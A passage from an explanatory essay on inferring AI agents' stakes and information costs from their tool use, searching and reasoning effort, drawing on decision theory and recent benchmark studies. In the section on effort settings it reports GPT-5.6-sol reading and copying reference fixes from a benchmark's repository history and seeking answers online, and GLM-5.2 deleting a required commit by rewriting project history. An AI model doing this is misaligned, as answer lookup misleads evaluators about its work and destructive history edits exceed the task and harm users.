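where the prize is worth 1 and V is the value of carrying on after finding that box empty. With two boxes V is 1, because the prize must be in the other one, and the simple rule is correct. With three boxes it can fail. Let the probabilities be 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175, and let γ be 0.7. Committing yields 0.65. If the agent inspects the likeliest box and finds it empty, two equally likely boxes remain, and the best it can do is inspect again, for a value of 0.7. Inspecting first therefore yields 0.7 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.7) = 0.6265. The agent should commit even though its confidence is below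 γ.

If a single box held the remaining 0.35, inspecting would yield 0.7 and the agent should inspect. The stakes still cancel out, but the choice now depends on how the probability is spread over all the boxes, so an analyst who used the simple rule could mistake a sensible commitment for overconfidence. The error does not affect the experiments, because Ding and colleagues scored the agents against the recursive calculation.

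### Supplying the agent with priors

Those experiments tested whether a language model makes better choices when the prompt states the probabilities it needs. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The first task was a set of 100 three-box problems with discount factors between 0 and 1.

| Condition | Problems in which every choice was optimal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No priors, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
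| No priors, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Priors, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Priors, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

Without priors, the model could not tell the boxes apart, so its low scores in the first two rows are not evidence of poor reasoning. The last two conditions, which had priors, are more informative. In one problem, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each inspection cut the reward by 80%. With reasoning off, the model opened the least likely box first and then a second one. With reasoning on, it calculated that opening the likeliest box first would give an expected reward of 0.192, so it chose that box without inspecting it, for an expected reward of 0.68.

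In the second task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions. It could retrieve one document before each answer, but doing so multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The supplied prior was the model's stated confidence after a statistical correction.

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
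| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and priors | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

With the priors, the model retrieved about as often overall, but much more at mild discounts and less at severe ones. Without them, it mostly answered if it could think of a plausible candidate and retrieved if it couldn't. The priors increased reward only slightly. The model without reasoning retrieved almost every time, which looks wasteful under the stated reward, but an agent that disliked wrong answers more than the reward function penalized them would also retrieve too often.

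In the third task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it didn't know. The file could have one of three delimiters, one of two quote characters, and zero or one header row to skip. Its name gave some indication of the format. A unit test revealed one of these features for certain, and running code gave the model feedback it could use to try again. Each test and each run discounted the reward. Depending on the condition, one run discounted it as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four. A small predictor trained on file names supplied the priors. Ding and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train versions of the model on the discounted reward.

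| Version | Unit tests per task | Code runs per task | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no priors | 2.67 | 1.42 | 0.958 | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with priors | 2.51 | 1.41 | 0.945 | 0.240 |
| Trained, no priors | 2.13 | 1.39 | 0.997 | 0.259 |
| Trained, with priors | 1.98 | 1.46 | 0.991 | 0.268 |

Training raised the reward about three times as much as the priors did, but the model without priors did not learn to adapt its first step to the penalties. In every task, it ran a unit test before running any code, even when the penalty for running code was half that for a test. An analyst might infer that it had a strong reason to avoid failed runs, although its training reward contained no such reason.

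The version trained with priors did adapt, and it earned significantly more reward than the version trained without them in the two conditions where running code carried the smallest penalty. A fixed strategy of running code first with the most likely format did about as well in three of the four conditions, and testing everything first did about as well in the fourth. The trained model's advantage was that it could switch between these strategies. Its average reward also depended on the quality of the priors, falling from 0.269 to 0.251 when the supplied probabilities were uniform and to 0.203 when they were confidently wrong.

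### Deciding when to stop

An agent that can search many times has to decide after each result whether to go on. The economist Martin Weitzman solved one version of this problem in 1979. An agent faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and its own known odds of containing prizes of various sizes. The agent can open as many as it likes but keeps only the best prize. Each box has a *reservation value* z, which satisfies

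average amount by which the prize exceeds z (counting zero when it falls short) = cost of opening the box.

Each box has a value z such that an agent already holding a prize worth z would be indifferent about opening it. The optimal policy opens boxes in descending order of z and stops once the best prize found exceeds the z of every closed box.

Suppose each box costs 1 to open. Box A has a 30% chance of a prize worth 10, and box B has an 80% chance of a prize worth 6. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose B, which has an average gain of 3.8 against 2 for A. But A has a reservation value of 6.67 and B only 4.75, so the agent should open A first, because it can still turn to B if A is empty. An analyst who compared only the averages might decide that the agent liked risk. To measure a box's reservation value directly, the analyst can offer a sure prize and raise it until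 the agent leaves the box closed.

Weitzman's rule no longer applies when finds are valuable only together. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study a controller that decides how many tools to give an agent before a task begins. Another program ranks the tools by relevance, and the controller takes them from the top. The payoff is 1 if the selection includes every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus λ times the total cost of the tools. Suppose a task requires two tools that cost 1 each, and λ is 0.2. Taking only the first tool yields −0.2, so a controller that looks one step ahead takes none and gets 0, even though taking both would yield 0.6.

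Relevance alone is also a poor guide when costs differ. If each tool adds value separately and λ is 0.2, a tool that adds 0.3 at a cost of 1 is worth using, but one that adds 0.6 at a cost of 6 isn't. An agent that picks the less relevant tool may therefore have judged relevance correctly.

Feng and colleagues trained a small classifier to compare the payoff from stopping with the best payoff from any longer selection. On 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, its average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.352 for a method that stopped once the selection seemed complete. The best stopping points in hindsight would have yielded 0.513. With unequal costs, the classifier averaged 0.331 and the completeness method 0.281. On 28 airline tasks, a simple threshold on relevance divided by cost had the highest average, though the sample is too small to rank the methods. In live retail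 runs, the classifier selected 4.4 of the 7 lookup tools for the agent, which then succeeded in 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven. Chance could explain that difference. The developer sets λ in such a system, so a log of the agent's tool use would partly reflect the developer's costs.

When each search gives another noisy reading of the same state, the agent should keep searching while its belief lies between two thresholds and commit once it crosses either. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) models such an agent in several environments, where the penalty for errors differs but the readings and the penalty for continuing are the same. If the analyst sees only the true states and the final actions, the test is still NIAS and NIAC, as Caplin and Dean found for learning in stages. *Inverse Reinforcement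 Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* explains that the whole sequence of readings acts as a single signal, because the agent's policy determines how many readings it takes but not what each is likely to show.

If the log also counts readings, the analyst can run a stricter test. Assuming every reading uses up the same amount of utility, that amount can serve as the unit of utility. In each environment, the agent's expected loss from errors plus its average number of readings must be no higher than if it had used its strategy from any other environment. Suppose the coding agent averages 2 readings and 70% accuracy in one batch, and 6 readings and 90% accuracy in another. In the first batch, it didn't take 4 more readings to gain 20 points of accuracy, so its stakes there are at most 20 readings. In the second it did, so its stakes there are at least 20.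 NIAC would have left the analyst free to choose how much utility the extra readings used up. An agent can still pass while overlooking a better strategy, because the test compares only the strategies it used.

In a simulation with 100 environments, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy recovered the costs of errors to within about 4% on average. This is a best case, because the simulated agent stopped optimally and the 4% comes from the tuning parameter setting that gave the smallest error. An analyst who didn't already know the true costs couldn't have identified that setting. The true costs also all lay between 4 and 10, so guessing 7 every time would have been off by about 24%.

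### How language models use tools

Optimal stopping implies that a run of useless results should make an agent more likely to give up on a source. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by making a search tool return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The agents had eight actions to answer each question. When the researchers asked them to judge each result, the agents called 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results useless. But after five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

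The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so searching may have seemed to have no downside. Stating both facts got the three smallest models to answer, but mostly on their last allowed action. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and did not raise their success rate. These models still waited until the limit when each call carried a penalty of 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a right answer. With the penalty stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but the timing of its answers had little to do with the evidence.

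An optimal agent with stakes of 1 pays 0.05 for a search only if it expects that search, or later ones it makes possible, to raise its chance of success enough to cover the price. Optimism about the tool or high stakes could therefore explain the continued searching, but the models' stated beliefs support neither explanation very well. At 595 decision points in the runs without a price, Llama-3.1-8B reported a better chance of success from answering at once than from continuing, yet it answered at only 32 of them. Higher stakes would have given it more reason to answer.

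*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call as a sign that the model expects the tool to help, and compares the calls with the measured benefit. In one task, models described people, places and things that real users had asked about. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched the web, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B always searched. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of questions and scored 0.85, the same as without search. Picking the better result for each question in hindsight, with or without search, would have raised its score to 0.94, though some of that gain is luck that no agent could foresee.

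The value-of-information formula never gives a negative value because it assumes that the agent can disregard a signal, which language models sometimes can't do. Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator on 97% of a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers and scored 0.02. When Wu and colleagues counted only its first calls, up to 20% of the problems, and used its unaided answers for the rest, it scored 0.14. The model would have done better to skip most of those calls even if calling carried no penalty, so its calls are poor evidence of what they were worth to it.

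If tools become more expensive, a rational agent gives up the least useful calls first. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with easy tasks that models could mostly solve without tools and hard ones that they almost never could. A prompt telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points for each call saved on easy tasks and by 42 points on hard ones, where it should have kept calling. Llama-3.3-70B responded more sensibly to the same prompt, cutting more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones. Its accuracy rose slightly on easy tasks and barely changed on hard ones.

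Sun and colleagues used a model's internal activations, recorded before it wrote anything, to predict whether it needed a tool. Their predictor scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the models know when they need tools but fail to act on that knowledge. The predictor may instead have picked up features of the task, such as very long numbers, that the model represents but doesn't use to decide whether to call a tool.

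Some calls have no informational value. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door to open and a register showing which key worked. The model could inspect a key first, but Yin explained in the prompt that this would only repeat the register. It still inspected one in 14 of 48 sessions. When the task followed an unrelated exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds, it inspected a key in none of 48. In a later experiment with two working keys, it inspected one in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was first in the menu and in 1 of 12 when it was second, and the door opened every time.

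An experimenter can guard against this by offering a useless inspection alongside the useful one and measuring the most the agent will give up for each. An agent that gives up anything for an inspection that provides no information is probably giving up too much for the useful one as well.

### People who buy too little information

People can err in the other direction. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, asked online participants to judge whether candidates had scored above a bar on a maths and science test. They knew that either 40% or 60% of candidates of the same sex as the candidate had done so. They could buy up to five signals about each candidate, each costing 5 cents and right 75% of the time. A right judgement earned $7 and a wrong one 50 cents, a difference of $6.50.

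For a candidate with a 60% chance of being above the bar, the first signal raises the accuracy of the decision from 60% to 75%, which is worth about 98 cents. If it is positive, one more signal can't change the decision, but two more, both negative, would. The option to buy two more is therefore worth about 33 cents and costs at most 10. A risk-neutral Bayesian who looks ahead like this always buys at least three signals. Participants bought 2.3 on average. They bought fewer than three in 54% of cases and none in 25%.

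The shortfall is less than 3 cents for someone who stops after two signals that agree with the prior, but more than $1.60 for someone who buys none. An analyst who assumed optimal behaviour and saw someone refuse the first signal would conclude that the stakes were at most 33 cents, about a twentieth of the true figure.

The refusals have several possible explanations besides indifference to the money. Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out participants refusing signals to avoid the mental effort of processing them. This is more plausible than the 98 cents suggests, because only one participant in ten received a bonus, and it depended on one of five candidates, so the first signal was worth about 2 cents on average. The expected price fell in the same proportion, but the effort stayed the same. On the other hand, participants had to complete a short filler task for every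 signal they skipped, and those who could choose spent about three minutes longer on the study than those who had to view all five signals.

Participants may also have been too sure of their first impressions. An irrelevant fact, how the candidate's sex compared with the other candidate's, shifted the estimates of those who bought nothing twice as much as the estimates of those who bought something. Anyone who starts out more than 75% sure gains nothing from a single signal. Others may have underestimated how informative the signals were, or failed to see that a second signal could be useful in combination with a third. Risk aversion is a less likely explanation. Coffman and colleagues point out that a signal also makes the large prize more likely, so a cautious person has no clear reason to refuse it.

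Measuring switching prices at several known priors could distinguish between some of these explanations. Low stakes would reduce what a person pays in proportion to the chance of error, whereas a fixed dislike of effort would reduce every price by the same amount.

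## The assumption that an agent can choose any signal

The people who judged test-takers for money could buy only one kind of signal, right 75% of the time, and only in whole units. Many economic models instead let the agent design its own signal. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe this freedom as the distinctive feature of rational inattention theory, in which any information is available but processing it takes effort. The agent chooses which states to tell apart and how finely. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) also lets it choose how many readings the signal can give. A coding agent with this freedom could choose a test that is right 83% of the time, or one that never misses a parser bug but often misses a cache bug.

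*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) uses a weaker definition, calling a set of signals *flexible* if an agent that can obtain one signal can also obtain any less informative one. The paper's results stay the same if every signal is available, because an agent behaves the same way whether a signal is unavailable or its information cost is too high.

### Which results need flexibility

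Maćkowiak and colleagues sort the theory's predictions by how much freedom each requires. Any model with noisy signals predicts random mistakes, and most models of costly learning predict that choices will track the state more closely when the stakes rise. The Shannon choice formula requires much more freedom. In its general form, the probability of action a in state ω is

P(a | ω) = P(a) e^(u(a, ω)/κ) / Σ P(b) e^(u(b, ω)/κ),

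where P(a) is how often the agent takes a overall, κ is the cost of one unit of information, and the sum runs over the available actions. For two fixes and even odds, this reduces to the earlier rule that the log-odds of a right fix equal the reward divided by κ. Each extra κ of reward therefore multiplies the odds of a right fix by about 2.7, however large the reward already is. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, calls this an attention elasticity of one and considers it a severe restriction on behaviour.

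An agent with only a few signals to choose from responds less smoothly. Suppose it can only guess, run a 70% test or run a 90% test, and the two tests have exactly their Shannon costs. It will guess when the reward is below about 0.41κ, use the 70% test up to about 1.43κ, and use the 90% test above that. An analyst who applied the formula just below and just above the second threshold would estimate κ at 1.69 and then 0.65 times its true value. The estimate would fall by about 60%, although κ was constant and the reward had barely changed.

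Predicting choices from a known cost function also depends on flexibility. Lipnowski and Ravid show that an agent's choices from a full set of actions usually determine what it will do when some of those actions are removed, if the cost is smooth and finite for every signal with finitely many readings and some technical conditions hold. The analyst can combine the utility revealed by those choices with the cost to calculate the best strategy for any smaller set.

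In their example with three fixes, an agent with the Shannon cost takes the harmful fix 20% of the time, and a third of the time when only that fix and one harmless fix remain. Suppose instead that the agent has just one test, which recommends each harmless fix 40% of the time and the harmful one 20% of the time. Its choices among three fixes will be the same as before. When one harmless fix is removed, it has to toss a coin whenever the test recommends the missing fix, so it takes the harmful fix 20% + ½ × 40% = 40% of the time. The first agent does better because it is flexible enough to redirect its learning to the two fixes that remain.

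One decision problem rarely provides enough evidence to tell whether an agent can choose any signal. Denti and Ravid identify one possible sign, assuming that more information always takes more resources to acquire. An agent that can choose any signal will take different actions at two beliefs only if no single action is optimal at both. If one action were optimal at both, the agent could take it without distinguishing between the beliefs, and so use fewer resources without making a worse decision.

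In the earlier handover example, the utility of handing over, m, had to be between 0.6 and 0.8. If m were exactly 0.8, handing over would also be optimal at the belief that led the agent to commit the cache fix. If m were exactly 0.6, the cache fix would also be optimal at the belief that led it to hand over. Flexibility therefore rules out only the two endpoints.

Denti and Ravid prove that, for almost all utilities, any behaviour consistent with some fixed signal is arbitrarily close to behaviour consistent with flexible learning. Ellis similarly finds in *Foundations for optimal inattention* that, within any one problem, an agent that always attends to the same information cannot be distinguished from one that chooses what to attend to under a constraint.

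### The same menu in every problem

NIAS and NIAC don't require that the agent can choose any signal, because the analyst can assign an infinite cost to the signals that are unavailable. Caplin and Dean allow infinite costs partly to cover models in which the agent can only sort the states into certain groups. But NIAC requires the available signals and their costs to be the same in every problem compared, since otherwise the information costs in its proof would not cancel.

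The agent in the earlier example failed NIAC because it was right 80% of the time at the low reward and 70% at the high one. If the high-reward bugs came from a project whose test suite wouldn't run, the agent couldn't have used the 80% signal there, so it may have done the best it could in both batches. Differences in the available signals can also make an agent pass. An agent that doesn't care about the reward might be right 70% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other just because the second project had better tests. If the second batch also carried the higher reward, the agent would appear to have responded to the reward.

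Prompts can easily cause this problem. Telling a model that a bug affects payments may raise the stakes, but it also gives the model information about where the bug is. Even "this one really matters" might make a model approach the task differently and find evidence it would otherwise have missed, whether or not it values the outcome more.

An experimenter could reduce the problem by stating both rewards in every prompt and using a letter to indicate which one applies, then swapping the letters in half of the trials. The prompts for the two rewards would then have almost the same wording. If accuracy still rose with the reward, the increase would probably not be due to differences in what the prompts revealed about the bug.

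### What a model can choose and what it can notice

A coding agent can choose whether to run a test, but it usually can't choose a slightly less accurate version that uses slightly fewer resources. Its control over reasoning is often coarse as well. Many models have an *effort setting* that lets a user or developer tell the model how much to reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at three to five settings each.

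The names of the settings don't identify a common set of signals. As Sun and colleagues explain, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Inkling's developer trained it with a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token. These methods mostly reward particular lengths of reasoning, so a higher setting won't necessarily do better on a given task. The user normally chooses the setting, so the choice is evidence about the user's utility, not the model's.

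A model's architecture and inputs limit what it can learn. A network that receives a shrunken X-ray can't detect a detail that the shrinking removed, however heavily its loss penalises missing it. Other facts may be in the input but harder to extract.

*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) shows how an analyst can misestimate utilities when some options are easier to learn about than others. Suppose a chooser has two options, each equally likely to have a high or a low value, and the first is easier to learn about. The chooser will pay more attention to the first option, so its choices will respond more strongly to that option's value. An analyst who fits a standard logit model will then overestimate the first option's high value and underestimate its low value. Similarly, if parser bugs produce clear error messages and cache bugs don't, an analyst could conclude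 that a coding agent cares more about parser bugs when it only finds them easier to recognise.

### Reasoning without new evidence

Unlike a test or a search, reasoning brings in no evidence from outside the model. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence, so it would gain nothing from reasoning and would not give up any utility to do it. The standard theory assumes such an agent, so it does not describe a model that reasons for an hour before answering, even if the model's behaviour is sensible.

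Suppose an agent already has facts that determine the combination of a safe, but working it out from them takes a very long calculation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that learning the first 20 digits has no value under the standard definition of the value of information. But anyone who had to do the calculation would want those digits.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, deal with this by having the agent choose a program and lowering its utility for the computation the program uses. The digits then have value because they save work. A faster computer has value for the same reason, according to *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), which also considers the value of learning a better algorithm. For the coding agent, general advice on how to trace a fault could be valuable even if it contained no information about the current bug.

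A model of this kind has to specify which programs the agent can run, how much running each one lowers its utility, and what the agent believes each will output before it runs them. *Algorithmic Rationality* notes that calculating the probabilities of those outputs may itself take computation that lowers utility. The agent might therefore have to think about how long to think, and the modeler has to stop this regress somewhere.

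An analyst who accepts these additions can treat the outcome of reasoning much like a signal by recording how often the model takes each action in each true state. However, a free extra signal can't hurt an agent that can ignore it, while more reasoning can make an answer worse, because the model may abandon a good answer and be unable to tell that it should have kept it.

For example, suppose the coding agent's first choice between two fixes is right 80% of the time. Further reasoning corrects 30% of its wrong choices but overturns 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy falls to

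0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

When the agent changes its mind, the new choice is right only 43% of the time. An agent that knew this would stick with its first choice and keep its accuracy at 80%, so the further reasoning would neither help nor hurt.

This mistake may not show in the final choices. If the error rate is the same for both fixes, each fix is right 78% of the time when the agent commits it, so the data pass NIAS. They can still fail NIAC. If a higher reward makes the agent reason for longer, its accuracy will fall from 80% to 78%. The agent would then fail NIAC because it responded to the reward in a way that didn't help, and an analyst shouldn't take the failure as evidence that it was indifferent.

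### The same tasks at different effort settings

Sun and colleagues held the tasks and prompts fixed and varied the effort setting. The eight models were three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks came from four benchmarks: 30 competition mathematics problems from AIME 2026, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and a sample of 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. At each setting, the models tried each mathematics problem ten times, each science question four times, and each command-line task and software problem once.

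The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.6-sol got right. The corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro removes a way to look up the answers.

| Effort | AIME | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 43.2 |
| Low | 96.7 | 91.0 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| Medium | 97.7 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 56.8 |
| High | 99.7 | 92.3 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 61.4 |
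| Extra high | 99.7 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 59.1 |

More effort usually raised the average score, but models sometimes failed tasks they had solved at a lower setting. When effort rose from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest settings. On GPQA, Inkling gained 21 questions between low and medium effort but failed all four attempts at each of five questions it had solved at low effort.

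Chance alone would cause many such reversals. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting and runs once at each, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore also examined public results for five of the models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high effort.

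Even under this rule, chance alone can produce many losses. A task with a 20% chance of success at both settings would count as lost about 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. Some losses may also come from the benchmarks' limits. Terminal-Bench tasks had time limits, and a SWE-Bench Pro run that passed but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, so a longer run could fail without reaching a worse answer.

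Some of the average results are harder to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off and 57.3% at low effort. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Inkling's score fell from 63.6% to 18.2%, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

One possible reason is that agents with reasoning turned off gather more evidence from their environment. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. In an agentic task, each call is a chance to run a command and see the result. The extra calls also made the runs with reasoning off 4.58 times as expensive. Changing the effort setting therefore doesn't hold the agent's other inspections fixed.

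### Spending and strategy

Sun and colleagues also compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.51-fold for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.04-fold for Claude Sonnet 5 between low and extra high effort. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Much of the increase in cost came from reprocessing a growing record of earlier steps, which raised the charge for input tokens from $0.17 to $0.60.

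If a user has to wait for the model, the value of their time adds to the cost of tokens. With that time valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort cost $4.62 per task, and waiting made up 73% of that.

This computation looks wasteful in hindsight partly because the comparison selects tasks by their outcome. An agent can't know in advance that its first solution will pass, so a check that finds no error may still have been worth running. Stronger evidence of waste is that the models didn't reduce their computation on easy tasks when the effort setting was high. Sun and colleagues describe effort as acting more like a fixed multiplier on computation than an amount the model adjusts to the task's difficulty. That is more like following an instruction to work longer than weighing each check against its expected benefit.

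Higher effort also changed which evidence the agents looked for. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's full history, including the reference fix for the task. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. On one task, with reasoning off, it worked out a fix in 15 calls for $0.19. At extra high effort, it did the same work, then found the reference fix and copied it over its own file, which took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

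The corrected environment removes the history and restricts internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, but the restrictions blocked the attempts. As the table shows, its success rate was the same at both settings, while in the original environment it rose by 16 points. With only 44 tasks, this doesn't prove that the lookups produced the whole gain, and some other models still improved with effort. But an analyst who saw only the original success rates could easily think longer reasoning caused an improvement that came from reading the answer.

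The agents also checked their work more at higher effort, but this didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 5, which also labelled the transcripts for the researchers, averaged 6.6 verification steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both settings. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort. At maximum effort it made more checks but rewrote the project's history, deleting a commit that the official test required.

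### Letting the model choose its effort

In most of these comparisons, the researchers chose the thinking level. They also asked models to choose a level before starting, based on the task description. They told the models that longer thinking took more time and cost more money, and instructed them to pick the lowest level they believed would still solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than levels assigned at random.

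This result shows that the models were poor at predicting how much reasoning they needed, but it provides little evidence about their stakes. An agent that maximised utility net of cost would accept some risk of failure if the cost of avoiding it were high enough. The prompt gave the models a rule to follow instead of that trade-off, so even perfect choices would not have revealed how much a model valued success.

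A simpler policy worked better in calculations by Sun and colleagues. Each model would start at its lowest reasoning setting and try again at the highest only if an external check rejected its first answer. For every model and benchmark, this policy succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, success rose for all eight models, but four of them cost more to run.

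Part of the advantage comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% of tasks at $3.80 per task under this policy, and 79.9% at $6.04 when allowed two attempts at extra high effort. The external check also provides evidence that the model didn't have when it chose its effort from the description. And because the policy keeps any answer that passes, a reliable check prevents a second round of reasoning from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

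## The assumption that the cost of information is known

When Sun and colleagues compared effort settings, they measured cost as the dollars a user would pay. An analyst who wants to infer a model's utility from how much it reasons needs to know the cost that the model's behaviour responds to, which may have little to do with dollars and may be zero.

### What might count as a cost

| Candidate cost | Who bears it | Can the model observe it? | How it could shape behaviour |
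|---|---|---|---|
| The bill | The user | Only if someone reports it | Through instructions to economise, or training for cheaper runs |
| Tokens | The user, who pays for them | Roughly, unless the provider displays a count | Through the count or a training penalty |
| Delay | The user, who waits | Rarely, unless it sees timestamps | Through time limits or training |
| Room left in the context | The agent, in its later work | Some models track it | By making the task harder to finish |
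| The user's attention | The user, who has to answer questions | Partly, from the user's replies | Through instructions, training or a built-in decision rule |
| A price in the prompt | Whoever pays, or nobody if the points are imaginary | Yes | Only if the model gives it weight |
| A training penalty | Nobody, once training ends | Not normally | By changing the model during training |

These costs can diverge even when they all depend on tokens. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes that the relationship between token count and computation, delay or price depends on the model's configuration and how the provider runs it. Anthropic's documentation page *Task budgets* describes a countdown that tells a Claude model how many tokens it has left. In the page's example, an agent makes two tool calls and writes a report, and the countdown falls by 19,000. The countdown includes each piece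 of text once, but the user's program resends the whole conversation with every request. The user therefore sends about 20,800 input tokens, some of which qualify for a discount, in addition to the 15,000 tokens the model generates. Because the countdown leaves out the resent text, a model that paced itself perfectly by it would not be minimising the user's bill.

Running out of context can hurt an agent even without an explicit penalty, because the agent may be unable to finish its task. According to Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks its available tokens throughout a conversation. Some inspections also take up context for longer than others. *Context windows* explains that Anthropic's system removes earlier thinking from what the model sees in later turns, although the user still pays for it. A tool result usually stays, and Ye, Yao and colleagues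 (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that the model then has to process it again on every later turn.

An explicit price can also differ from what the agent gives up. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the agent sees a price for each tool call and has a total spending limit. If leftover money is worth nothing, an agent that makes a call priced at 3 gives up only what else it could have bought with that 3. Near the end of a task, that may be nothing. Other costs fall on the user and affect the agent's choices only if it is designed to take them into account. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that weighs the expected benefit of a clarifying question against the mental effort it demands of the user.

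### How a wrong cost distorts the inferred stakes

Suppose the coding agent has a 30% chance of error and buys a perfect check at any listed price up to 3 points. Dividing this switching price by the chance of error gives inferred stakes of 10 points. But if the agent responds as though the price were half the listed figure, it is willing to give up at most 1.5 points, and its true stakes are 5 points, half the inferred figure.

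An analyst can't detect this mistake by varying the chance of error. At error rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, the agent stops buying at listed prices of 3, 2 and 1, just as an agent with stakes of 10 that took the price at face value would. The analyst can also use the wrong estimate to predict correctly which checks the agent will buy at other listed prices. But the analyst will go wrong when comparing the estimated stakes with something else, such as the agent's reward. If a right fix earns 5 points, for example, the analyst will conclude that the agent cares twice as much about being right as its reward justifies, when it actually gives too little weight to the price.

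Whether a choice counts as sensible also depends on the assumed cost. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tested how models that read images and text choose between physical experiments. One option was a combined report with a price of 2. The researchers later rescored the same choices as if the report had cost 1, which made it one of the cheapest ways to settle some questions. The score of one model, Qwen 7B, rose from 36.5% to 46.5%.

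If the cost of information varies between tasks, an analyst can mistake a lower cost for higher stakes. Suppose the agent runs a perfect check in one project whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%, and in another whenever it exceeds 10%. If the check costs 1 in both projects, the stakes are 5 in the first and 10 in the second. If it costs only 0.5 in the second project, perhaps because the test suite produces less output, the stakes are 5 in both.

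### How training installs a cost

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at many tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score falls with length or tool use, the model can learn to write less or use tools less, and it may continue to do so after training, when there is no longer a penalty.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used this method on a small reasoning model. To each of about 40,000 maths problems they added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

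(1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

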